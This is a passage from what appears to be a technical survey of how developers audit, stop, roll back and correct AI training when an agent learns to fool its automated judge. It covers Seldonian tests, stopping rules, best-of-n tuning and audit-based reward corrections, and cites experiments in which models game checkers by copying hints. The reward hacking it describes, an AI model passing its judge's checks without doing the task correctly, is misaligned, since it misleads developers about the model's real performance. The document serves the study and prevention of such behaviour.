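$$\text{observed loss at }\lambda\;+\;\text{sampling margin}\;+\;\tau(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)\le\alpha.$$

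The last term is a reserve for the applicants' response, and $\tau$ must be at least $\gamma$. Suppose the tolerance is 30%, the sampling margin is 4 points and $\tau$ is 1.5. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 requires a reserve of 15 points, so the bank can do this only if the observed loss at 0.9 is at most 11%. It then collects new data at 0.9 and repeats the calculation until the next move would be very small.

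The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true loss stays within the tolerance at every threshold the bank uses and the final loss is not far below the tolerance. It does this by dividing $\delta$ over the largest possible number of rounds, as developers can do with a series of checkpoints.

Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with a simulated response, in which applicants lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that was enough for automatic approval. The loss was the share of applicants who received automatic approval and then fell seriously behind on payments. The tolerance was 30%, $\delta$ was 10%, and each round used 2,000 labelled cases. They calculated an upper bound of 1.38 for $\gamma$. With $\tau$ set to 1 or 2, almost every run ended with a loss no higher than the tolerance and no more than 8.2 percentage points below it.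 The share of runs that missed this range rose above 10% only when $\tau$ was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, so the calculated $\gamma$ was probably too cautious. These runs used a normal approximation for the sampling margin, which is weaker than the exact bounds the theory allows.

They also limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is more useful when serious losses are rare. This took 10,000 cases per round and a larger reserve. All the runs they show ended within the limits, which allowed a final value between 13% and 25%.

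An agent in training responds to its judge much as the applicants respond to the bank. If the developers lower the score that an answer needs to pass and then continue training, the agent may learn new kinds of false pass. To use this method, the developers would need to choose a value of $\gamma$ that covers the agent's response before they see that response. In the credit simulation, the researchers could calculate $\gamma$ because they had written the applicants' rule. If an agent discovers a new way to fool its judge, the error rate can change abruptly after a small change in the threshold, and the developers cannot rule this out from past rounds of training.

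## Deciding when to stop or roll back

After each audit, the developers have to decide whether to continue training. Suppose they tolerate an exploitation gap of at most 14 points. The audit at checkpoint A found 48 false passes in 400 answers, which gives a 95% upper limit of 15.0 points on the gap and, by the same method, a 95% lower limit of 9.4 points. The tolerance lies between the two limits, so the audit does not settle whether A is acceptable, and the developers need a rule for such cases.

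### Two burdens of proof

A lenient rule stops training only if an audit proves that the gap is above the tolerance, meaning that the lower limit is above 14 points. A strict rule stops training unless each audit proves that the gap is within the tolerance, meaning that the upper limit is 14 points or less. At A, training continues under the lenient rule and stops under the strict rule. The true gap at A is 12 points, so continuing is correct, but the developers cannot tell this from the audit.

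With 400 audits, the lenient rule stops training at 69 or more false passes, and the strict rule at 45 or more. The table shows how often each rule stops training.

| True gap | Lenient rule stops | Strict rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points (reference policy) | almost never | almost never |
| 9 points | almost never | 7% |
| 12 points (checkpoint A) | 0.1% | 70% |
| 14 points (the tolerance) | 4% | 95% |
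| 17 points | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 36 points (checkpoint B) | almost always | almost always |

Each rule limits the chance of one kind of mistake to 5% per audit. The lenient rule seldom stops an acceptable policy, but it lets a policy with a 17-point gap continue more than half the time. The strict rule almost never lets that policy continue, but it stops A in 70% of audits.

If the developers stop at A and return to the reference policy, they lose 13 correct answers per hundred and the computing time they spent on training. If they keep training a policy that already exploits the judge, the exploitation can get stronger. Between A and B, the agent loses 18 correct answers per hundred. That loss matters little if nobody uses the agent until a final audit, but much more if people rely on it during training. The lenient rule may therefore be good enough for a research run, but the strict rule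 is needed when the agent is in use.

More labels reduce the conflict. With 240 false passes in 2,000 audits, the upper limit at A is 13.3 points, so the developers would continue under the strict rule. They would need about 2,400 audits to have a 90% chance of passing A.

### Applying the rules at every checkpoint

With the lenient rule, false alarms accumulate over repeated audits, so developers have to divide the permitted error among the checkpoints or use anytime-valid limits.

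The strict rule does not need this correction because it ends the run at the first failed audit. It can accept an unacceptable checkpoint only if the first such checkpoint passes its audit, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many checkpoints there are. This guarantee requires a fresh random sample from each frozen checkpoint. It covers only the claim that each accepted gap is at most 14 points, so developers who want to publish a separate numerical limit for every checkpoint still have to divide the allowed error among the checkpoints.

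The protection also depends on stopping at the first failure. If the developers audit a failed checkpoint again, they give it a second chance to pass by luck. If they return to an earlier checkpoint and train again, they also add to the risk, because the new attempt has its own first unacceptable checkpoint. With three attempts, the total chance of a wrong acceptance could reach 15%, unless the developers decide beforehand how to divide the 5% among attempts.

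Unnecessary stops accumulate under the strict rule. If ten successive checkpoints each have a gap of 9 points, the chance that at least one fails its audit is 53%.

### Returning to a certified checkpoint

When the strict rule stops a run, the developers return to the last checkpoint that passed. Its certificate is still valid if the judge and the population of prompts have not changed, because later training did not alter the saved copy. The developers should also audit the reference policy before training starts, to have a fallback if the first checkpoint fails. An audit that finds 20 false passes in 400 reference answers puts an upper limit of 7.2 points on that policy's gap.

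Developers need only an old checkpoint's weights and its settings for sampling answers to use it, but they need more to resume training from it. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback procedure that also restores the state of the optimizer (the program that updates the weights), the learning-rate schedule and the step count.

One method trains a model on legal questions with a main reward and, one at a time, six auxiliary rewards for features such as the format of legal citations. If the best score on a development set improves too little over a set number of evaluations, the method restores the best checkpoint since the current auxiliary reward began and moves on to the next reward. Changing the reward matters because resuming with the same one could lead the model back to the same behaviour. On a benchmark of 3,462 legal cases, this whole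 stage of training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 0.767 to 0.779. The procedure offers no guarantee because it chooses the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores. Developers would need a fresh audit to certify that checkpoint.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends a simpler rule. Developers stop training if the reward rises for 200 steps or more while the agent's win rate against its starting version stalls. They then return to the last "clean" checkpoint. The rule does not specify the probability of wrongly calling a checkpoint clean.

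### Seldonian tests

The strict rule is an example of a more general design. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values unacceptable. In the invented run, $g$ would be the gap minus 14 points. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$, and the algorithm's designer must ensure the condition holds. Thomas and colleagues present this as moving the burden from users, who may not be experts in statistics, to designers.

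A common version has three steps:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy, by any method.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper limit on $g$ for the candidate. Return the candidate if the limit is zero or less, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The division serves the same purpose as a fresh audit of the checkpoint with the best score. The option to return nothing is necessary because there may be too little data to prove any candidate acceptable, or no acceptable candidate.

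Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and $g$ was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the initial policy. Their algorithm changed the initial policy only when the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common, and could find improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar.

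The guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as a success, so it does not give the probability that a returned policy is acceptable. Suppose a company runs the test with a 5% error rate on 100 candidates that are all slightly above the tolerance. About five could pass, and all five would be unacceptable, even though the company stayed within its error rate.

### A Seldonian test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied this design to language-model training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They used human comparisons of answers to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. They then trained the language model to maximize the reward while keeping its average cost below a threshold.

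During training, the method added a safety margin to the candidate model's average cost, proportional to the estimated standard error of that average, to make the candidate more likely to pass the final test. The test computed an upper limit on the average cost of the candidate's answers to separate prompts. If the limit was above the threshold, the method returned no solution, and the developers could go back to the base model.

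They ran the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, using 1,000 training examples, a threshold of zero and a permitted error of 10%. No returned model exceeded the threshold on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, 30 without a failure would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But the training sets were resamples of the same data, so the runs weren't fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the training produced acceptable candidates, but not that the test would have caught an unacceptable one.

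A second experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, with 72,000 training examples and another 4,000 for the test. The method met all five thresholds, from 0 down to −12. An earlier method without the margin or the test missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. With only one run per threshold, the experiment gives little evidence about failure rates. The extra caution did not seem to make the model less helpful. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it found the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and the earlier method's in 30.

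The main weakness is that Chittepu and colleagues bounded the average output of the cost model, not harm as people would judge it. The agent trained against the same cost model that the test used, so if it had learned to give harmful answers that the model scored as harmless, the test would not have detected them. The average can also be below zero when the cost model scores some answers as harmful. The theorem also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Hoeffding's inequality could replace the normality assumption if the costs were bounded.

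To bound the exploitation gap in this way, developers would use human audits in the final test. They could use judge scores and earlier audits to choose the candidate. The candidate would still need a margin, because in a test with 400 audits, one with a true gap just under 14 points would nearly always fail, while one with a true gap of 9 points would pass 93% of the time.

### Stopping by the angle between two rewards

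*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires no audits during training, but developers must know in advance how much the judge's reward can differ from the true reward.

The rule treats policies and rewards as vectors. The vector for a policy $\pi$ is its occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent answers each prompt once, this is determined by the prompt frequencies and the answer probabilities. A reward is a list of the same length that gives the value of each action in each state. A policy's average judge reward is then the sum of the products of matching entries:

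$$\hat J(\pi)=\eta^\pi\cdot\hat R.$$

Some changes to a reward vector, such as adding 1 to the reward of every answer, do not affect how it ranks policies. Karwowski and colleagues remove the effect of such changes with a projection $M$ and define $\theta$ as the angle between the projected judge reward and the projected true reward. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

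This geometry explains why true reward can rise and then fall. At first, the policy can move straight in the direction of the judge's reward. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, this also increases the true reward. But probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn. The new direction still increases the judge's reward, but it may reduce the true reward. The same can happen at each further boundary, where the policy has to turn again.

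The stopping rule (Corollary 1) compares successive policies. Training should end at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\;\lVert M\hat R\rVert.$$

The left side of the inequality is the judge reward gained per unit of policy movement, and the right side is the sine of the angle times the size of the projected judge reward. The developers discard $\pi_{i+1}$ and keep $\pi_i$. The paper's pseudocode has this inequality reversed, so anyone who implements the rule should follow the corollary.

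To see why the rule works, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the policy's movement and the judge's reward. The left side divided by $\lVert M\hat R\rVert$ is $\cos\varphi$. The true reward can lie up to $\theta$ further from the direction of movement than the judge's reward does, so the step can reduce the true reward only if $\varphi+\theta$ is more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$.

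If $\theta$ is 30 degrees and the judge's reward has size 1, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose one update moves the policy by 0.1 and raises the judge's reward by 0.06. The ratio is 0.6, so training continues, and a true reward of size 1 must have risen by at least 0.012. If the next update is the same length but raises the judge's reward by only 0.04, the ratio is 0.4. The true reward could then fall by as much as 0.011, so the developers reject the update.

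Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of movement never rises during training, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. If the gain sometimes rises, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents a decline.

The stopping rule was tested on small artificial environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated problems. The experiments in each environment used judge rewards at various distances from the true reward and trained policies with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, but this never happened with the stopping rule.

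Stopping early lost 10% of the true reward on average in the random problems, about 30% in ordinary grid worlds and 44% in a grid world with a cliff. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where preventing a decline is essential.

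### Why sampled agreement does not limit the angle

The guarantee requires $\theta$ to be a true upper limit on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if $\theta$ is too low, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments, but an estimate from ordinary audits can be far too low.

The angle is hard to estimate from an audit of sampled answers because it gives equal weight to every possible answer, including those the policy almost never gives. Suppose one prompt has 1,000 possible answers, and the reference policy gives 100 of them 99.9% of the time. Half of those 100 are correct, and the judge grades all 100 correctly. The other 900 answers are all wrong. An audit of 400 reference answers has a 67% chance of including none of the 900, in which case it would find perfect agreement between judge and auditors. The angle is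 zero if the judge rejects all 900 and 77 degrees if it passes 450 of them, but an audit that includes none of the 900 cannot distinguish these two cases.

To limit the angle, developers would have to label random answers drawn from all possible answers, or assume that the judge's errors on rare answers resemble its errors on common ones. Random labels would be of little use for a language model, because nearly all possible answers are meaningless strings. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the correlation between the judge's reward and the true reward, weighting each answer by how often the reference policy gives it. An audit can therefore estimate this correlation from answers sampled from that policy, but their guarantee also requires a limit on how far the trained policy diverges from the reference.

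Agreement with human labels on a sample can be misleading even before training exploits the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories. With the same prompt, the judge agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Predicting the peak from fitted curves

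Other stopping rules use past experience or signs of decline, without a limit on the chance of error. An influential early example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized language models against them.

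They found that gold reward followed simple curves in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Developers who know both coefficients can calculate where the gold reward peaks. For best-of-$n$ selection, the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, this gives $d=2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples per prompt. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

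Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Its coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's comparisons in place of gold reward, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

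These curves help with planning but do not give a certificate. Fitting them requires gold scores for the judge in question, and the formulas do not bound how far the next policy might depart from the curve. A peak for one method also does not apply to another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar result. In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, and it did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

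### Stopping after repeated declines

Developers can also wait until quality starts to fall instead of predicting the peak. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. The program ends a job after the model's evaluation score falls twice in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

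In a test of EvalStop on simulated jobs, 60% of the jobs that trained against a learned reward model had scores that peaked partway through and then fell because of reward hacking, while the rest kept improving. EvalStop stopped 99.3% of the hacking jobs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped every reward-model job at a fixed point wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy jobs. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off stopped only 38.3% of the hacking jobs.

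EvalStop became less reliable as the evaluation scores became noisier. For scores on a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowered the share of hacking jobs it caught to 89% and raised the share of healthy jobs it stopped to 7%. At 0.12, it caught 70% of hacking jobs and stopped 14% of healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the program on records of real training.

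The simulated healthy jobs improved throughout, which made false alarms less likely. If a job's true quality is constant and its scores vary independently, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over six evaluations, roughly the number in the simulated jobs, the chance of at least one such sequence is 52%. Stopping a job that has levelled off does little harm, but the program cannot distinguish such a job from one that is getting worse.

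EvalStop also needs an evaluation that the agent has not learned to exploit. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, offer a signal that does not require evaluating quality. They measure how far each answer's internal representation in the reward model lies from those of the starting policy's answers. They flag an answer if less than 1% of the starting policy's answers would lie that far out, and suggest using the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop. In their experiments, hacked answers were usually outliers and other answers were not. But the 1% figure assumes a normal distribution, and the signal measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is correct.

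### Choosing how many answers to compare

Best-of-$n$ selection is easier to control than training because the only choice is $n$, the number of answers to draw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that average true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ increases. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best $n$.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this value from a set of answers with both judge scores and true rewards. If $u$ is again the share of answers that score below a given one, and $r(u)$ is the average true reward at that level, best-of-$n$ has an average true reward of

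$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

HedgeTune finds the $n$ at which the derivative of this expression is zero. Suppose true reward equals $u$ for the lower 95% of answers and zero for the top 5%, which fool the judge. A single answer has an average true reward of 0.45. The best choice is $n=4$, which gives 0.62. With $n=16$, the average falls to 0.39, which is worse than not selecting at all.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the scores to make the judge misleading for the top 5%. They tuned a softer form of selection, which sometimes passes over the highest-scoring answer. With about 50 or more samples, this method achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$. Tuning also prevented the decline in true reward with small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one.

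The theorem describes the shape of the true curve, but HedgeTune estimates the curve's peak from a sample and gives no confidence limit. The estimate can depend heavily on a few labels. In a random sample of 400 labelled answers, only about 20 would be in the judge's top 5%, yet best-of-16 would return an answer from that group 56% of the time.

Developers can still use HedgeTune, or any other rule without a guarantee, to choose the candidate for a Seldonian test. If HedgeTune selects $n=4$, they can audit 400 new answers from best-of-4 selection. If those answers fail the test, they can deliver single answers from the reference policy, which they have already certified.

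## Using audits to correct training

Stopping a run or returning to an earlier checkpoint gives up what the agent would have learned next. Developers can also use audit labels to change what the agent learns, making false passes rarer and correct answers more common. This correction requires audits because, as Moya and colleagues proved, developers cannot tell from the judge's verdicts which accepted answers to discourage.

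### Why the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues analyse an idealized form of training. The judge accepts or rejects each answer and never rejects a correct one, and the model's weights move continuously in whatever direction raises the pass rate fastest. Let $p$ be the pass rate and $q$ the hacked share, so that the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. It changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl[p(1-q)\bigr]=(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}-p\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

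The first term is the gain from passing more answers, and the second is the loss from a rising hacked share. Between the reference policy and checkpoint A in the invented run, the agent gains 18 points from the first term and loses 5 to the second, which leaves the 13-point improvement. Between A and B, it gains 4.5 points and loses 22.5.

To explain why $q$ rises, Moya and colleagues compare three directions in the space of the model's weights. Moving along $s_c$ is the fastest way to raise the logarithm of the probability of correct answers. The directions $s_h$ and $s_r$ do the same for false passes and rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

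$$(s_h-s_c)\cdot(s_c-s_r)\;+\;q\,\lVert s_h-s_c\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour false passes over correct ones. Suppose correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and false passes sound the most confident. An agent that learns to sound confident will then give more correct answers, but its false passes will increase by a larger factor.

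The second term is hack bias. False passes contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly as that share grows. Hack bias is never negative, but leakage can be. If negative leakage outweighs the bias, the hacked share falls.

In the simplest case, a policy chooses among one correct answer, one false pass and one rejected answer, with a separate adjustable weight for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. Such a policy could not produce the invented run, where the hacked share rises from 7% to 38%. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so learning one kind of answer can make another kind more likely.

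Moya and colleagues tested this account on a small artificial task with eight prompts, where they knew which answers were correct. In one comparison, every run started with a pass rate of two thirds, a hacked share of 30% and a hack bias of 1.2. They varied only the features of the rejected answers, which changed the leakage. With leakage of +1, the share of correct answers rose briefly, then began to fall. With −1 it rose for longer before falling, and with −3 it rose throughout. The starting pass rate and hacked share are therefore not enough to predict whether training will make the agent worse.

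### Projected audit correction

An obvious use of audits is to train against the false passes they find. But because the same weights also produce correct answers, this can make correct answers rarer. In one version of the artificial task, it initially reduced both false passes and correct answers.

Projected audit correction removes the part of the push that would change how fast the pass rate grows. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $h=pq$ for the share of all answers that are false passes. The gradient $\nabla$ of a quantity is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it fastest. The corrected training follows

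$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\nabla p-\lambda P\,\nabla h,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction and $P$ removes any component that points along $\nabla p$. Every accepted answer is either correct or a false pass. If the correction leaves the growth of the pass rate unchanged, whatever it takes from false passes must go to correct answers.

Suppose the next stretch of ordinary training would add 1 point of correct answers and 2 points of false passes. With a correction worth 1 point, it would instead add 2 points of correct answers and 1 point of false passes. With a correction worth 4 points, it would add 5 points of correct answers and remove 2 points of false passes. The pass rate rises by 3 points in all three cases, so the judge's score would look the same.

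### The bound on the hacked share

Under further assumptions, Moya and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that the hacked share at time $t$ satisfies

$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\bigl(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\bigr).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $t$ is training time, which for small updates is roughly the number of updates times the learning rate;
- $q(0)$ is the hacked share when the correction starts;
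- $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, which the developers choose;
- $\kappa$ is a positive number that measures how well the correction works, such that $\lVert P\,\nabla h\rVert^2\ge\kappa h$ throughout training;
- $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure toward hacking, meaning the rate at which the judge's reward alone raises the logarithm of the ratio of false passes to correct answers.

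The proof compares two rates. The judge's reward raises the hacked share $q$ at a rate of at most $q(1-q)D$, which is never more than $D/4$. The correction lowers $q$ at a rate of at least $\lambda\kappa q$, so $q$ must fall whenever it is above $D/(4\lambda\kappa)$.

With $\lambda\kappa=1$, $D=0.4$ and an initial hacked share of 0.30, the bound is about 0.17 at $t=1$ and 0.13 at $t=2$, and tends to 0.10. Doubling the strength of the correction would halve the long-run limit to 0.05. With $\lambda\kappa=0.1$, the long-run limit would be 1, so the bound would allow any hacked share.

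### What the bound assumes

The theorem requires full audit coverage, meaning that the audited answers include every false pass the policy could produce during the period. This is impossible for a language model with an enormous number of possible answers. Moya and colleagues show that partial coverage can be enough if the push against the audited false passes also works well enough against the rest. Random audits give the right push on average if developers weight them as they would to estimate the false-pass rate, but the push from a single batch can still be in the wrong direction.

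The correction must also stay strong enough, which gets harder as it lowers the false-pass rate $h$. If $s_h$ keeps the same length and direction relative to $\nabla p$, halving $h$ cuts $\lVert P\,\nabla h\rVert^2$ to a quarter, but the theorem's condition allows it to fall only by half. A value of $\kappa$ that is valid when a third of answers are false passes may therefore be much too high when 1% are.

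The theorem assumes exact gradients and continuous movement. Real training estimates gradients from a sample of answers and takes finite steps, usually with an optimizer that rescales them. The judge, the correct labels and the mix of prompts must also stay fixed. If the judge rejects some correct answers, the total share of correct answers can fall even while the correction reduces false passes.

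Even if all these conditions held, developers could not calculate the bound from the judge's scores, because both $D$ and $\kappa$ depend on how training affects correct answers and false passes separately. In the artificial task, Moya and colleagues knew every label and could estimate both numbers from the completed run. They note that checking the bound at a series of times did not certify it between those times. The theorem explains how a correction can work, but it does not give developers a bound they can certify.

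### Correcting a language model

The experiment with Qwen2-0.5B, in which the model replaces digits and the checker looks only at the last two, also tested the correction. All runs in the table started from the same checkpoint. Each produced 320 answers in 20 rounds of training, and the results are averages over five runs. The unprojected correction discourages false passes without protecting growth in the pass rate.

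| Training | Checker accepts | Correct | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No correction | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

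The checker's acceptance rate is almost the same after every kind of training, but the share of correct answers ranges from 2% to 98%. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 labels per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

The projection sped up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, 85% of answers to a separate set of prompts were correct with the projection and 66% without it. By the end, the simpler correction did at least as well.

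The theorem requires full coverage, so it does not apply to the quarter-audited result. Even the fully audited runs only approximate the theorem's conditions, because the audits covered every accepted answer in each sample rather than every false pass the model could produce, and training used estimated gradients and finite steps. Moya and colleagues also rescaled each correction to be at least as large as the ordinary update. This keeps the correction from shrinking as false passes become rare, but it means that $\lambda$ varied, whereas the theorem requires it to be constant.

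The task also made correction easier, because the model had already learned the correct method from demonstrations and most of the hacking came from copying a hint. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* found that on harder coding tasks, random audits can fail to remove hacking at a budget where targeted audits succeed.

### A reward that is right on average

Instead of correcting the update, developers can correct the reward. Wang, whose robot example showed why a learner needs outcome labels, uses a doubly robust return. A learned model first estimates whether an answer is correct, and randomly chosen answers then receive a trusted label. Let $f$ be the estimate, $R$ the true reward, and $\rho$ the probability of obtaining the label. Let $A$ be 1 if the developers obtain it and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward for the answer is

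$$f+\frac{A}{\rho}(R-f).$$

This formula also removes bias from audits with unequal selection probabilities, but here it supplies a reward for each answer. Suppose a wrong answer has an estimated reward of 0.9, and developers verify 5% of answers. The agent usually receives 0.9. One time in 20, developers find the mistake and the reward is $0.9-20\times0.9=-17.1$. The average is $0.95\times0.9-0.05\times17.1=0$, which is the true reward.

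Like the audit formula, the return is unbiased because $A/\rho$ averages 1, so the estimates cancel and leave $R$. An agent therefore gains nothing on average by learning to fool the estimate. As with the audit formula, selection must be random with a known probability, and the estimate must be fixed in advance. The label must also be correct, although Wang gives an adjustment for labels that are wrong at a known random rate.

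The estimate affects only the noise. For a given answer, the variance of the return is

$$\left(\frac1\rho-1\right)(R-f)^2.$$

With 5% verification, the return for a wrong answer has a standard deviation of 3.9 if the estimate is 0.9, but only 0.44 if it is 0.1. A more accurate estimate therefore lets the agent learn from fewer labels, though an inaccurate one does not change the average return.

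Wang notes that an unbiased reward does not make the whole training procedure unbiased. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, limits the size of each update and reuses data several times, which introduces bias even when every reward is exact.

### Arithmetic with a misleading suggestion

Wang tested the doubly robust return by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve arithmetic problems. Each prompt included an answer from a supposed classmate, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the training score came from a learned estimate of correctness, and the other half was a bonus for giving the classmate's answer. A program that checked the arithmetic supplied the true outcomes.

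Each run trained on 25,600 answers, and the table gives averages over three runs. The rows with about 1,250 verified answers used 5% verification.

| Reward during training | Answers verified | Final accuracy | Answers matching the classmate's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training score alone | 0 | 0.318 | 99.7% |
| Training score, with a KL penalty ten times as strong | 0 | 0.798 | 42.2% |
| True outcome where verified, training score elsewhere | 1,242 | 0.320 | 99.3% |
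| Verified outcomes only, weighted by $1/\rho$ | 1,288 | 0.975 | 31.7% |
| Doubly robust | 1,263 | 0.965 | 32.2% |
| Doubly robust, recalibrated | 1,288 | 0.981 | 31.4% |
| True outcome for every answer | 25,600 | 0.982 | 31.5% |

Without verification, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.82 to 0.32, as the agent learned to copy the classmate almost every time. The recalibrated version adjusted the estimate using earlier labels and verified more often where the estimate had larger errors. By verifying 5% of answers, it reached an accuracy of 0.98, the same as verifying every answer.

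The weighting prevented the hacking. Simply replacing the score with the true outcome on verified answers did not help, because the other 95% of answers still received the bonus for copying. Training on verified outcomes alone, with no learned estimate, reached 0.975.

The estimate mainly made learning faster. Accuracy averaged over training was 0.949 with the recalibrated return and 0.901 with verified outcomes alone. But Wang had already used 4,096 verified answers to build the estimate, which brought the total for the recalibrated return to 5,384 labels. Training on 5,060 verified outcomes without an estimate gave an average accuracy of 0.936, so the advantage for a similar number of labels was small.

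Wang built the exploit into the score, and the program's labels were exact. If human auditors supplied the labels instead and consistently missed some kind of mistake, the same method would reward the agent for making it.

### Fresh audits for the corrected policy

A corrected policy still needs a certificate, but developers cannot get one from the labels they used to train it. Suppose they use the 48 false passes found at checkpoint A to correct training, and the agent learns to avoid only those 48 answers. If they then reweighted the old audit by the new policy's likelihood ratios, they would estimate a gap of almost zero, no matter how many other false passes remained.

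Labels from a training round carry information about the policy as it was before the update that uses those labels, but there may be too few to give a useful limit. The quarter-audited runs of Moya and colleagues averaged fewer than four labels per round. Even if four independent labels on accepted answers showed no false passes, the 95% upper limit on the hacked share would be 53%.

In separate experiments on artificial memory tasks, Wang froze each trained policy, verified 2,000 new episodes, and used them to compute a 95% lower limit on the policy's average value that remains valid no matter when sampling stops. The limit was correct in 551 of 560 runs. Wang counts the cost of these labels separately from the cost of training, so developers who correct an agent with audits need to budget for both.

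## Checking the assumptions that the loop breaks

A confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for false assumptions. Some assumptions are fairly easy to check or maintain. Developers can rescore anchors to see whether the judge has changed, re-estimate stale error rates, limit the range of the judge's scores to rule out heavy-tailed errors, and recalibrate when deployment changes the prompts. The assumptions in the table are harder to maintain because training an agent against a judge, or using audits to improve the agent, tends to make them false.

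| Assumption | Bounds that need it | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge keeps making the same mistakes | Any that reuse labels or error rates from an earlier policy | Training favours the mistakes that the judge still makes | Audit the current policy |
| The reference policy already shows every exploit | Any that reweight old labels without a cap on the likelihood ratio | Training finds exploits too rare for the old audit to contain | Cap the ratio, or audit again |
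| Auditors label correctly | All that use audits | The agent learns mistakes that people also miss | Have experts recheck a random sample |
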